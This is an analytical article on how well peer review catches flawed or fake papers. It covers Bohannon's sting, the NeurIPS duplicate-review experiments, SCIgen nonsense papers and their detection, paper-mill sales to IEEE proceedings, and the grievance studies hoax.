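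The last row shows that journals that reviewed the paper accepted it more often than the rest. This may be because an editor can read a paper, see that it is hopeless, and reject it without review. Rejection without review may therefore be a sign of good editing, but if a journal accepted the paper without review, probably nobody read it. Much of the review that did take place dealt with formatting and language. Reviewers recognized any of the scientific problems in only 36 of the 304 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those 36 despite the reviewers' comments.

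*Science* is a subscription journal, and supporters of open access attacked the investigation within hours. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the open-access publisher PLOS, argued that the problem was peer review in general, and that blaming open access for it was like blaming the international finance system for wire-transfer scams. He pointed out that *Science* had published a notorious paper in 2010 about bacteria that supposedly used arsenic in their DNA. In a later exchange, he told Bohannon that testing only open-access journals had implied, intentionally or not, that they were worse than others. Bohannon replied that this was shooting the messenger, and said he had left out subscription journals because they take too long to review papers.

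Eisen was right about the comparison. Slow review is an understandable reason for leaving out subscription journals, but without them as a control, Bohannon's results can't show whether they would have accepted the paper less often. One might expect them to do better, because a journal that earns a fee from every paper it accepts has an obvious motive to accept bad ones. Even without the control, Bohannon showed that a large number of journals calling themselves peer-reviewed would accept a paper with glaring faults, and this was worth knowing. Three journals closed after the article appeared, and an association of open-access publishers expelled two of its members.

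The investigation's one informative comparison is between the two lists from which Bohannon drew his journals. The Directory of Open Access Journals was supposed to include only respectable journals, while librarian Jeffrey Beall's blacklist covered "predatory" publishers, which take authors' money and provide little or no review. Among publishers that completed the process, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, as did 45% of those in the directory. The blacklist did identify worse publishers, but a listing in the directory was not much of a guarantee. The overall acceptance rate of 62% partly reflects how many journals came from each list.

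Rejecting a single terrible paper is weak evidence that a publisher is honest, for the same reason that accepting one is weak evidence about a good journal. Phil Davis, who writes about scholarly publishing, was therefore wrong to conclude from the 82% that Beall was falsely accusing nearly one publisher in five.

*PLOS ONE*, an open-access journal that charges fees, rejected the paper after what Bohannon considered the most rigorous review of all. It was the only journal to raise the paper's ethical problems. Journals belonging to Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer, which also publish subscription journals, accepted it, so the business model alone evidently doesn't determine whether a journal accepts such a paper.

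### When two committees judge the same paper

Missed errors and disagreement between reviewers are different failings, and either can occur without the other, though people often cite them as if they were the same. If every reviewer overlooks a mistake, the reviewers agree about it. Two reviewers may also see the same strengths and weaknesses in a paper but differ over whether it is exciting enough to accept.

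NeurIPS has twice measured how much its reviewers disagree. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of submissions at random and gave each to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the remaining 43, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 43 papers, roughly half of which the other rejected.

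*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%) and both accepted 99. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so they agreed more than chance would predict, but their decisions were still closer to random than to full agreement.

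The figures are easy to confuse because, as Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery*, 50.6% appears for both years with opposite meanings. In 2014 it was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted, and in 2021 it was the share that the other committee rejected. Huang also points out that authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers in the 2021 experiment after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues kept these in the total, where they could only count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, very close to the 2014 figure.

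Some of the disagreement may have come from the authors. Beygelzimer and colleagues had asked them to respond to each committee independently, but some focused on the copy with the better scores. In 50 cases they commented only on that copy. This could have increased the disagreement between committees, although only two of those 50 papers were accepted.

The 2021 chairs asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the split papers what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% the respondent thought the other committee had been right. Some comments described cases in which one committee had found a significant problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

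Some disagreements arose because one committee missed an error that the other caught, but serious cases seem to have been rare. The chairs accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had recommended acceptance. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the papers were eventually accepted. Even with those two included, such cases make up only 3% of the 203 splits. So most of the disagreement was about merit rather than a fatal error that one side had overlooked.

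The experiment couldn't reveal fatal errors that both committees missed, so this doesn't show that they missed few. Shah's results suggest that there could have been many. The ethics flags show how little two committees can overlap. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If each committee had caught most of the papers that deserved a flag, the lists would have overlapped much more, unless most of the flags were mistaken. Reviewers were unsure what counted as an ethical problem, though, so they may not miss incorrect proofs at the same rate.

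Reviewers can be consistent without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting the references, which would agree with each other and both be wrong. As a rough test of accuracy, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant relationship with citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of importance and a worse one of soundness, but the result is some reason to think that review filters out some weak work.

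The NeurIPS figures also help interpret the rejections in Peters and Ceci, since NeurIPS and the psychology journals were about equally selective. If half of the accepted papers would fail a second review, as at NeurIPS, the chance of at least eight rejections in nine would be only 2%. Inconsistency on that scale therefore probably does not fully explain the rejections. Something else may have counted against the resubmitted articles, such as their obscure affiliations or the age of their findings, or psychology reviewers may have agreed less than NeurIPS reviewers do. The missing control would have helped to decide between these explanations.

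It is uncertain whether inconsistency has grown along with AI conferences. The 2021 chairs saw no sign that it had. Huang used public review scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another large AI conference, from 2017 to 2025. The estimates range from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. However, they come from a model that underestimated how often the committees disagreed when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment with the usual four reviewers per paper.

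### From missed errors to wrong decisions

The *BMJ* experiments show that one reviewer, working for about two hours, will probably miss most of the major errors in a paper that has many. But editors rarely rely on one reviewer. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching a given error, independently of the others, at least one of two will catch it 51% of the time, and at least one of three will 66% of the time.

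Those figures are too high, because some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose that a third of errors are obvious enough for 80% of reviewers to catch, and that only 5% catch each of the others. The average is still 30%, but two reviewers will together find only about 39% of the errors, and three will find about 43%. Adding reviewers mostly produces more reports of the same obvious mistakes. Reviewers caught some errors in the *BMJ* papers far more often than others, which suggests that real reviewing is closer to this second case.

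A missed error also need not lead to a wrong decision. The untrained *BMJ* reviewers found barely two of the nine major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. That rejection rate is much more reassuring than the error count for a paper with many major errors, but it is less reassuring for a paper with a single fatal error, like Shah's variants, because a reviewer who misses the error may have no other reason to object. In *FLAWS*, which Shah co-wrote, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) observe that reviewers in controlled studies have missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. Papers by competent authors who have made one bad mistake probably resemble Shah's variants more than the *BMJ*'s test papers.

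Planted errors may be unusually hard or unusually easy to find, but there is also some evidence from real ones. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, a study of randomized trials found that reviewers had identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in the authors' reporting. A missing detail in a report is different from an invalid method, but this result is no reason to think that planting errors made reviewers look worse than they are.

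None of these experiments measured how often reviewers object to things that are not wrong. The *BMJ* investigators did not send comparable reviewers the same papers without the added errors, and Bohannon sent no sound paper about lichens. Trained reviewers found more of the planted errors and recommended rejection more often, but without reviews of clean copies, we can't tell whether they had become better at telling good papers from bad or more critical of everything.

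## How did computer-generated nonsense get published?

The reviewers who missed planted errors were reading papers that otherwise made sense. SCIgen, a program that three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in 2005, produces computer science papers that make no sense at all, yet publishers have put out hundreds of them. For most of these papers, there is no public record of whether a reviewer read them, and in the most famous case no reviewer had given an opinion, so their publication doesn't show that reviewers approve whatever they are sent.

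### How SCIgen builds a paper

SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for replacing placeholders with words or with further placeholders. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its placeholder regardless of the surrounding text. If the only rule for a sentence were "We VERB NOUN using NOUN", and the grammar supplied 5 verbs and 20 nouns, the program could produce 5 × 20 × 20 = 2,000 sentences, from "We emulate compilers using hash tables" to "We refine compilers using compilers". All of them would be grammatical, but the program cannot check whether they make sense.

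The number of sentences grows much faster if a rule can lead back to itself. *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, by Labbé, Labbé and Portet, gives a toy grammar that parodies Winston Churchill's most famous speech. Its basic clause is "We shall VERB in the PLACE", with six verbs (including "sing" and "dig") and six places, which makes 36 sentences. Two other rules add another clause, and one of them also adds a second place. Together they allow 9,072 sentences with two clauses, and there is no limit on the number of clauses.

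SCIgen builds a whole paper in the same way. It starts with a fixed outline of title, abstract, introduction, model, evaluation and so on, fills each section with sentence templates, and then fills the templates with jargon. One template for an opening sentence has slots for a kind of scientist (SCI_PEOPLE) and a technical term (SCI_GENERIC_NOUN). In one paper it became "Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for congestion control", and the rest of the sentence credited congestion control with the evaluation of web browsers. The program also adds graphs, diagrams and a list of references.

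Each sentence sounds like English because people wrote the templates. But the sentences don't follow from one another, because the program picks each phrase without regard to the paper's supposed topic. A computer scientist who tried to follow the argument should notice this within a page. The students said on MIT's *SCIgen* page that they wanted "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

### Accepted without a review

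The students, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, sent two SCIgen papers to the 2005 World Multi-Conference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics (WMSCI) in Orlando. According to a Reuters report quoted in Giberson's *A Methodology For The Emulation Of B-trees*, they chose it because it was notorious among computer scientists for how many emails it sent asking for submissions. The organisers rejected one paper and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy".

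MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reports that WMSCI accepted "Rooter" as a "non-reviewed paper", a detail that retellings often leave out. The organisers had received no opinions from reviewers. They withdrew the invitation to speak once the hoax became public. By then 165 people had donated $2,401.43 for the trip, so the students rented space in the conference hotel and gave three randomly generated talks.

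Two attempts are far too few to estimate an acceptance rate. The result is evidence about WMSCI's organisers, who were willing to put a paper on the program that nobody had vouched for. That is arguably worse than a careless review for anyone relying on the conference's standards. The result can't be used to assess the reviewers' judgement, because they made no judgement about the paper.

A 2008 prank comes closer to a failure of review. Someone using the name Herbert Schlangemann sent a SCIgen paper to a software engineering conference in Wuhan. One of the sponsors was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes the proceedings of thousands of conferences. The organisers accepted the paper, invited Schlangemann to chair a session based on a fictional CV, and sent a review. The reviewer said the authors could "clearly identify important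 features" of their subject, but advised them to connect their ideas with clearer transitions. Most of the rest of the review was jargon of the kind SCIgen produces, and probably came from the paper. The reviewer may have read the paper and been fooled by it, or someone may have pasted in a few lines to fill in a form.

The remedy depends on whether anyone read the paper. If reviewers read nonsense and approve it, a journal can look for better reviewers or give them more time. If nobody reads the paper, those changes will not help, and someone has to check up on the organisers or editors. Bohannon's fake cancer papers exposed both problems, since some journals accepted them after real criticism from reviewers and others with no sign of review.

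### From prank to fraud

SCIgen was free to download, so people who wanted a publication could use it as easily as hoaxers could. People were already paying for easy publications. In 2008, the Russian biologist Mikhail Gelfand placed a translation of "Rooter" in a journal that charged 4,000 rubles and that doctoral candidates were using to meet a publication requirement. The journal lost its accreditation two weeks later.

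In 2010, Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, showed that nonsense could also produce an academic reputation. He invented an author called Ike Antkare (read aloud, "I can't care") and generated a large set of SCIgen papers under that name, which cited one another. Google Scholar, which collects papers from the open web and counts their citations, picked them up, and Antkare's h-index overtook Albert Einstein's. The h-index, a common summary of citation counts, is the largest number *h* such that an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If 100 papers all cite the other 99, their author has an h-index of 99.

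The Antkare experiment involved no editors or reviewers, so it did not test peer review. But it shows why someone would want a meaningless paper. If a university or a ranking counts publications and citations without checking their content, such a paper helps its author as much as a sound one.

People generally trusted subscription databases more than Google Scholar because publishers supply their contents. In *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* (2013), Cyril and Dominique Labbé reported finding SCIgen papers in those databases too. Nobody had come forward to say these papers were hoaxes. Cyril Labbé later said that academics and students, many of them in China, appeared to have bought them to pad their publication records.

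The motive is hard to prove in any single case, because a prankster who never announced the hoax leaves the same trace in a database as a fraudster. However, later work found that some people using SCIgen had edited its bibliographies to insert genuine references. A prankster would have little reason to make these edits, which raised the citation counts of real authors.

### Finding the fakes by counting words

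The Labbés found these papers by measuring how different two texts are in their vocabulary. Take two texts of equal length, *n* words each. For every word *i* that appears in either, count its occurrences in the first text (*aᵢ*) and in the second (*bᵢ*). The distance between the texts is

*D* = Σ|*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*| / 2*n*

It is 0 if the texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If one text is longer, its counts are first scaled down to the length of the other. Here is the calculation for "The reviewer read the paper" and "The editor read the paper":

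| Word | First text | Second text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| reviewer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| editor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| read | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| paper | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The distance is 2/10, or 0.2, meaning that the texts differ in a fifth of their words. Word order doesn't affect the distance, so the absurd sentence "The paper read the reviewer" is at distance 0 from the first sentence.

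A clustering program then joins the two closest texts into a group, calculates the average distance from that group to every other text, and repeats the process until all the texts are in one tree. Texts by one author on one subject tend to end up on the same branch. Labbé and colleagues tried this with 12 SCIgen papers, 12 real computer science papers, and texts from several other generators. The SCIgen papers formed a tight, separate group. Their average distance from the real papers was 0.62, well outside the normal range for different people writing in the same genre at the same time.

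SCIgen's papers were easy for software to detect because SCIgen has a small vocabulary. A 10,000-word passage generated by SCIgen contained about 1,540 different words, compared with about 2,180 in a passage of the same length by computer scientists. SCIgen's sentences were also shorter, averaging 13.7 words against 17.3, and more uniform in length. A reviewer with a single paper would probably not notice these differences, but a program comparing hundreds of papers can easily detect them without understanding the text.

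### What the publishers did about it

*More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that in February 2014 IEEE and Springer were removing about 120 papers that Cyril Labbé had reported to them. More than a hundred were in IEEE's database and 16 in Springer's. All had supposedly passed peer review, under committees that included senior academics. Even arXiv was already screening submissions automatically for such fakes.

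The following year Labbé and Springer released SciDetect, a free program that recognizes SCIgen papers by their built-in phrases and structures. Proto (2022) credits it with leading to hundreds of retractions. That is hard to reconcile with a count by Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse. Their paper, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021), identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 of them (5%) and silently removed another 34 (14%). They were still distributing the other 197, and in some cases selling them, without any warning. Silent removal is better than nothing, but it leaves anyone who has already cited the paper without an explanation.

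Cabanac and Labbé estimated that SCIgen papers made up 75 in every million papers in computing. Finding papers this rare requires a detector that almost never flags genuine ones. A detector that flagged one genuine paper in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million papers and at most 75 correct detections. Cabanac and Labbé's detector was correct for 83.6% of the papers it flagged, which was possible only because genuine papers are almost never worded like SCIgen's.

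We can't infer from the low prevalence of SCIgen papers that reviewers were good at stopping them, because nobody knows how many were submitted, and the false acceptance rate depends on that number. If people submitted 300, review barely existed at the venues they chose, but if they submitted 100,000, those venues rejected nearly all of them. The count of published papers is also likely to be too low, because someone who rewrote enough of SCIgen's phrases could have escaped detection.

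### Why the method fails on text from language models

Labbé and colleagues found the weakness of their method when they tested it on a different kind of generator, a Markov chain, which picks each word according to how often it followed the preceding word or words in a collection of real text. In Tony Blair's speeches as prime minister, for example, "majority of" occurs 246 times and is followed by "people" 69 times, so a chain trained on those speeches would follow "majority of" with "people" 28% of the time.

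The researchers trained a Markov chain on Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses. It produced gibberish, including a proposal to "extend tax credits to drink, honey". But the two fake speeches used Obama's vocabulary, and the clustering program put them on the same branch as the five real ones. Any reader could have picked out these fakes, whereas SCIgen's papers got past some people but were easy for the program to identify.

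A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text, has neither of these weaknesses. It learns its word choices from human writing, as the Markov chain does, so it is not limited to SCIgen's small vocabulary. It also bases each word on much more of the preceding text than the chain does, so its sentences follow from one another. LLMs also remove SciDetect's other advantage. The students wrote a fixed set of phrases for SCIgen and published the code, so anyone can look up the phrases or generate a thousand sample papers for comparison. An LLM has no such list, and its style varies with its instructions and from one version to the next. Detectors for LLM text exist, but they have to rely on statistical tendencies rather than known templates.

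An editor would learn less about a paper from even a perfect detector of LLM text than from SciDetect, which detects SCIgen's output. SCIgen cannot produce a sound paper, so a venue that recognized its output could reject the paper at once. An LLM can write up a real experiment accurately or an invented one plausibly, so an editor who knows that an LLM wrote the text still doesn't know whether the experiment was real.

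### Papers advertised for sale

Long before LLMs were any good, fraudsters also ran text through paraphrasing software so that plagiarism checks would not recognize it. The software replaces standard terms with odd synonyms, so "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". Cabanac and Labbé adapted their SCIgen script to search for these "tortured phrases". An analysis presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scholarly publishing, found 20,066 articles from 2005 to 2024 with enough tortured phrases to be suspect, more than 80 times the number of SCIgen papers. Of these articles, 7,518 were in conference proceedings, and IEEE had published 82% of those.

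Many suspect papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on their author lists. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) traced such papers through advertisements, without analyzing their prose. They collected advertisements from more than 200 social media channels, mostly on WhatsApp and Telegram, and compared the advertised titles with those in IEEE proceedings. Software suggested matches, and people assessed them. Of 4,407 advertised titles, 2,062 matched papers in 366 proceedings.

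This 47% is not an acceptance rate, because reviewers may not have rejected every paper whose title had no match. The mill might have renamed some papers, sent them to another publisher or never found a buyer. A match also doesn't prove that every author paid, because someone who did the work could have sold the remaining places. The researchers did not establish who or what wrote the papers, so the 2,062 can't all be counted as machine-generated.

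Sellers operated openly. The Chinese journalist 李 (2026) reported in *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* that one Facebook advertisement offered fifth place in the author list of a paper about managing soil fertility for about $64 and first place for $87. Yagmur Ozturk, who co-wrote the study with three others, told Berroir (2026) in *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés* that some mills gave discounts for buying several papers and sent their customers New Year greetings.

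Some of the advertisements were for papers that conferences had already accepted. Reviewers may have finished with these papers before the buyers' names were added, in which case careful reading could not have revealed the sale. An organiser could have caught it by questioning changes to the author list. But Ozturk also described the papers as poor, with generic content, irrelevant examples and graphs that conveyed no information. Reviewers could have rejected such papers for their quality without knowing they had been sold.

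It is unclear whether reviewers had a real chance to do so, and IEEE could not easily find out. Outside organisers run many of the conferences and handle the reviewing, and IEEE receives only the final versions of the papers. It has the right to inspect the organisers' peer review but usually does so only after someone has found a problem. Two decades after WMSCI, people again had to ask whether anyone had read the papers, this time on a much larger scale.

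IEEE had retracted only 66 of the 2,062 papers by August 2026. In late October it retracted 1,417 at once, apparently the largest single batch by any publisher, and wrote in the notices that the papers might have been sold. That brought the total to 1,622, or 79% of the list, according to another Chinese journalist, 王 (2026), in *创纪录的撤稿*. The publishers of the SCIgen papers had formally retracted 5% of them. IEEE did much better, though it had a ready-made list and a good deal of publicity pushing it to act.

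IEEE pointed out that the batch made up less than 0.06% of its conference papers over six years, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*. The average is not very reassuring, because the papers were concentrated in certain places. At one conference, matched papers made up 23.51% of the proceedings. Of the 109 conferences with at least five matches, 95 took place in India, where some universities require publications for a doctorate. The researchers looked only at advertisements in English, so they could easily have missed similar markets in China and elsewhere.

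The true number is probably higher in India too, since mills often delete their advertisements after a few weeks or months. Abalkina and colleagues noticed another sign that can be found without the advertisement. At some conferences, as many as 73% of the papers had exactly six authors. Abalkina suspects that buyers may be unwilling to pay for seventh place because of how IEEE's website displays author lists.

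## What did the grievance studies project show?

In 2017 and 2018, James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 fake papers, mostly for journals in gender studies and related fields. They called these fields "grievance studies" because they thought scholars there cared more about political grievances than about truth. Lindsay has a doctorate in mathematics, Pluckrose edited the online magazine *Areo*, and Boghossian taught philosophy at Portland State University, which later investigated him over the project. (He is not the Paul Boghossian who defended Sokal.) Unlike people who buy papers from mills and hope nobody will look at them closely, the three planned to reveal the hoax. Journals accepted seven of the papers, and commentators nicknamed the project "Sokal squared".

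### An early answer that people forgot

Lindsay and Boghossian had already tried a smaller hoax. In May 2017 a journal that charged authors to publish ran their article on "the conceptual penis", which blamed penises for climate change, among other things. Critics replied that the journal would print almost anything, and the two later accepted much of this criticism.

For the larger project, Lindsay and Boghossian joined Pluckrose. *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian, 2018) sets out the group's three rules: they would aim for ranked, peer-reviewed journals, never pay a fee, and confess if an editor or reviewer asked whether a paper was a hoax. They also promised to report the results even if the project failed.

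The project's authors first tested whether highly regarded journals would publish obvious hoaxes, and by November 2017 they had found that the journals would not. Editors rejected the early papers without sending them to reviewers, and the authors wrote that they had been wrong to expect anything else. They deserve credit for reporting this, but later accounts tend to leave it out. For example, New Discourses' *Panel* (2024), a post on Lindsay's own website, describes the project as showing that journals could accept "nonsensical submissions".

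The authors then asked what such journals would publish. They started each paper from a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical, and looked for real published work to cite in support of it. When reviewers criticized a paper, the authors revised it as the reviewers wanted. They called this "reflexive ethnography", meaning they studied an academic culture by joining it. Pluckrose and Lindsay (2019), in *Academic Freedom or Social Justice*, call it an "audit". Like an audit, the project had rules and reported its failures, but the authors also rewrote rejected papers and submitted them elsewhere, as a hoaxer would.

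### Seven out of how many?

The authors had to stop early. In July 2018 a Twitter account that mocks poor scholarship drew attention to their paper about dog parks, and reporters could find no trace of its supposed author. The authors went public on October 2. By then journals had accepted seven papers and published four of them. The authors had given up on six, and they listed the other seven as still in play. The acceptance rate depends on what one counts:

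| What is counted | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 20 | 35% |
| Papers the authors listed as accepted or abandoned | 13 | 54% |
| The same, plus two papers that journals had just rejected | 15 | 47% |
| All submissions to journals | 48 | 15% |

The authors guessed that 10 to 12 papers, or 50% to 60%, would eventually have succeeded. That is possible, but they were generous in calling all seven papers "in play". Journals had rejected two of the seven after peer review, and the authors had run out of time to send them elsewhere. *Hypatia*, a leading journal of feminist philosophy, had told them three times to rewrite and resubmit a paper about classroom discrimination. They described the journal as "surprisingly warm" to it.

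The last row uses a total of 48 submissions to 29 journals, which Lindsay disclosed later, according to the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi (2018). Al-Gharbi calculates a success rate of 23% because he also counts as successes four papers that journals had invited the authors to revise. The rate per submission is the better guide to how often a journal accepts a hoax paper, and it would have risen somewhat if the journals still considering papers had accepted them.

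### The dog park study

The authors invented "Helen Wilson", who claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours at three dog parks in Portland, Oregon, watching dogs mount each other and recording how their owners reacted. *Gender, Place and Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography, accepted Wilson's paper in February 2018 and chose it as one of 12 lead articles for its 25th anniversary. *Dog Park*, published by New Discourses, reprints the paper with some of the reviews.

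The fieldwork was fictional, and reviewers had no normal way to find that out. Wilson reported inspecting the genitals of just under 10,000 dogs. Owners supposedly intervened more often when a male dog mounted another male than when he mounted a female. The finding would have been interesting if true, and one reviewer wrote that the fieldwork "contributes immensely" to the paper.

The authors later argued that the numbers were preposterous enough to reveal the hoax. Geoff Cole, who studies human vision at the University of Essex, disagreed. In *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, Cole (2021) points out that Wilson's figures come to about ten dogs an hour, and that real researchers have spent 12 months observing dogs' mating behavior. He is right that the rate is not absurd for someone counting dogs, but it is harder to believe of someone who claimed to have examined each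 one "closely and respectfully" and to have asked some owners about their sexual orientation. The authors say reviewers did question one number, the rate of one "dog rape" an hour.

Reviewers could, however, see the weaknesses in the argument from the text. Wilson used the word "rape" for unwanted mounting while admitting that a human cannot easily tell what a dog wants, which she attributed to "my own situatedness as a human, rather than as a dog". She then drew lessons from the owners' behavior about how to reduce sexual violence by men. This inference would have been weak even with genuine data, because an owner who separates two male dogs may just be afraid of a fight. A reviewer could have said so without doubting the data, but one called the paper "incredibly innovative, rich in analysis". The acceptance reflects badly on the reviewers' judgement, although the invented data probably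 made the argument look better supported than it was.

The paper was also less outrageous than its authors made it sound. They told the public that it recommended training men like dogs. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, found that every reference to dog training was metaphorical, as the paper itself stated. Cole found that they had also exaggerated several other papers, and thinks they misremembered what they had written. Three doctoral candidates at the London School of Economics, Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), had noticed the problem within weeks, but most journalists relied on the authors' summaries. Many readers therefore judged the journals for accepting proposals that the papers did not make.

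### The chapter from *Mein Kampf*

*Affilia*, a feminist journal of social work, accepted "Our Struggle Is My Struggle", which the authors described as part of a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with fashionable terms swapped in. It became the most notorious of the 20 papers. It contained no invented data, so any criticism of the reviewers has to be based on its argument or its source.

The argument was that feminists should unite in solidarity with the most oppressed women instead of emphasizing individual choice. This is an ordinary political position, though people can reasonably disagree with it, and a competent reviewer could have found it worth publishing.

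Reviewers also would not easily have recognized the source. In the chapter, Hitler explains how to build up a political party. Al-Gharbi cites a *Haaretz* essay in which a historian of Nazism called it "one of the least ideological and racist parts" of the book and thought that even a Hitler scholar would not recognize it in the rewritten version. Cole ran the paper through two plagiarism checkers and got similarity scores of 0.2% and zero. Lindsay had said that he and his co-authors replaced "our movement" or "party" with "intersectional feminism", but that phrase appears only four times in the paper, and none of those passages matches Hitler's wording.

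Some of the structure survived. Lindsay said he and his co-authors had turned Hitler's 14-point plan into one with eight points. Cole found five shared ideas, such as a refusal of half-measures, but they are vague enough to fit most political manifestos. Hitler wanted a "ruthless and fanatically one-sided" movement, whereas the paper warned feminists against being selfish.

The authors wrote two other papers from parts of the book in which Hitler attacks Jews, redirecting the attacks at white people in one and at men in the other. *Sociology of Race and Ethnicity* rejected the first after review, and *Signs* rejected the second without review. The version that a journal accepted was based on the chapter about party organization. The reviews of the first paper were still friendlier than one might hope, and one reviewer called the author's struggle with her own whiteness "refreshing".

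The reviewers of the accepted paper liked its politics, and some said so. But at *Feminist Theory*, at least, political agreement was not enough. The journal had already turned the paper down after a reviewer who was "extremely sympathetic" to its argument and politics declined to recommend publication in its current form.

### A defense of gender studies that failed

If flattery were enough to get a paper published, *Hegemonic Academic Bullying* should have been accepted easily. It argued that hoaxing gender studies is wrong because the field fights oppression, but that hoaxing fields that support oppression is right. It treated hoaxing physics as roughly neutral, though an endnote put it slightly on the ethical side because physicists supposedly prefer "masculine" straight lines to "feminine" fluids.

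No important part of the paper depended on secret fabrication. Its main evidence was quotations from the websites of 17 journals and 63 university departments, many of which described their purpose as social justice or activism. The quotations show what the departments say they want to do, but the paper treated them as proof of the departments' moral worth.

The central argument was worse. The paper imagined a journal run by the Ku Klux Klan and said that hoaxing it would be justified. It then claimed that "the inverse is also true", so hoaxing a journal that opposes oppression must be wrong. This does not follow, because someone can approve of hoaxing the Klan and still think it acceptable to test a good journal. The paper also recommended punishing academics for some kinds of formal criticism of the favored fields. In the version that the authors posted online, one sentence breaks off in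 the middle of the word "Yes".

The *Journal of Gender Studies* rejected it without sending it to reviewers, so its politics were not enough to get it past the editor. The editor may have recognized that the argument was bad, or may just have thought that the paper didn't suit the journal.

The authors had more success with a later paper on the same theme, "When the Joke Is on You", which argued that people who mock social justice scholarship do so out of ignorance and a wish to protect their privilege. *Hypatia* accepted it after revisions, and a reviewer called it "excellent and very timely". The authors took this as partial support for their suspicion that journals would publish an argument for a double standard. But the philosopher Justin Weinberg, whom Cole quotes, considered one of the papers "a reasonable synthesis of others' ideas about oppression and humor", a description that fits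 this one. If Weinberg was right, *Hypatia* accepted a competent paper whose authors did not believe its argument.

### From seven acceptances to a corrupt field

Pluckrose and colleagues limited their claim to particular fields. They said that most scholarship is sound and that they had not shown academia to be corrupt. They thought a rigorous field would not have published even one paper as bad as theirs, and that reviewers had often asked them to be more biased. They concluded that "just about anything" could get published if it fitted the moral orthodoxy and showed knowledge of the literature. They called on universities to review these fields, as well as sociology and anthropology.

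The project's results don't support the claim that "just about anything" could get published. As al-Gharbi points out, 77% of the submissions led to neither an acceptance nor an invitation to revise, even though the hoaxers were trying to give the journals what they wanted. Al-Gharbi also says that peer review filtered out junk more than three-quarters of the time. This overstates the result, because these journals may reject just as large a share of sincere papers. Al-Gharbi expects that sincere papers would have done better, which is plausible, but the hoaxers didn't submit any for comparison.

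The authors later explained that writing rigorous papers as a control would have taken several months, which is a fair excuse for leaving them out. But they could have made a control with much less work by changing a paper's politics, as Epstein had changed the result of his invented study. For example, they could have sent half of the journals a version that gave the same dog park data a conservative interpretation.

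The project allowed a rough comparison between types of journal, though only by accident. The sociologist Gabriel Rossman, whom al-Gharbi quotes, counted six decisions by sociology journals, all rejections. Journals in gender and cultural studies accepted, or asked for revisions to, 11 of 15 papers. If the type of journal made no difference, all six sociology decisions would be among the rejections only about 0.4% of the time. Rossman concluded that the problem lay with fields whose names end in "studies".

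Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but other explanations are possible. The journals did not all receive the same papers, and the authors knew the literature on gender much better than they knew sociology. Al-Gharbi notes that leading sociology journals prefer quantitative work and that most of the fake papers were not quantitative. A sociologist might have fooled those journals with bad statistics. The authors had even less basis for including research on race in their conclusions, since no race studies journal accepted any of the papers.

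Invented data may also have raised the acceptance rate. Journals accepted three of the five papers with invented data, compared with four of the other 15. Al-Gharbi and Cole both emphasize this pattern, but the numbers are small. If invented data had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 21% of the time.

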